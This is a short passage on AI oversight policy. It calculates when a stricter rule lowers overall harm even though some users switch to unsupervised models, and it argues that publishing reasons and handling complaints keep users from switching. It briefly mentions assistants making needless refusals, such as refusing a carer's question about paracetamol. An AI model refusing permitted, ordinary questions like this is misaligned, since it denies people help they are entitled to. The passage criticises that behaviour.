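A stricter rule can reduce harm overall even if some users switch to an unsupervised model. Suppose the rule lowers the rate of harmful answers on a closed model from 2% to 1%, while users who switch get harmful answers 10% of the time. If a share *x* of users switches, the overall rate is 1% × (1 − *x*) + 10% × *x*, which is below 2% as long as fewer than one user in nine switches. The people most determined to get harmful answers are the most likely to switch, so an overseer should measure the effect on them separately.

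Much of this oversight gives users little reason to switch to an unsupervised model. Publishing reasons for a rule change or answering complaints doesn't make an assistant less useful, and correcting needless refusals makes it more useful. The carer who couldn't get an answer about paracetamol had less reason to switch after an ombudsperson took up his complaint.
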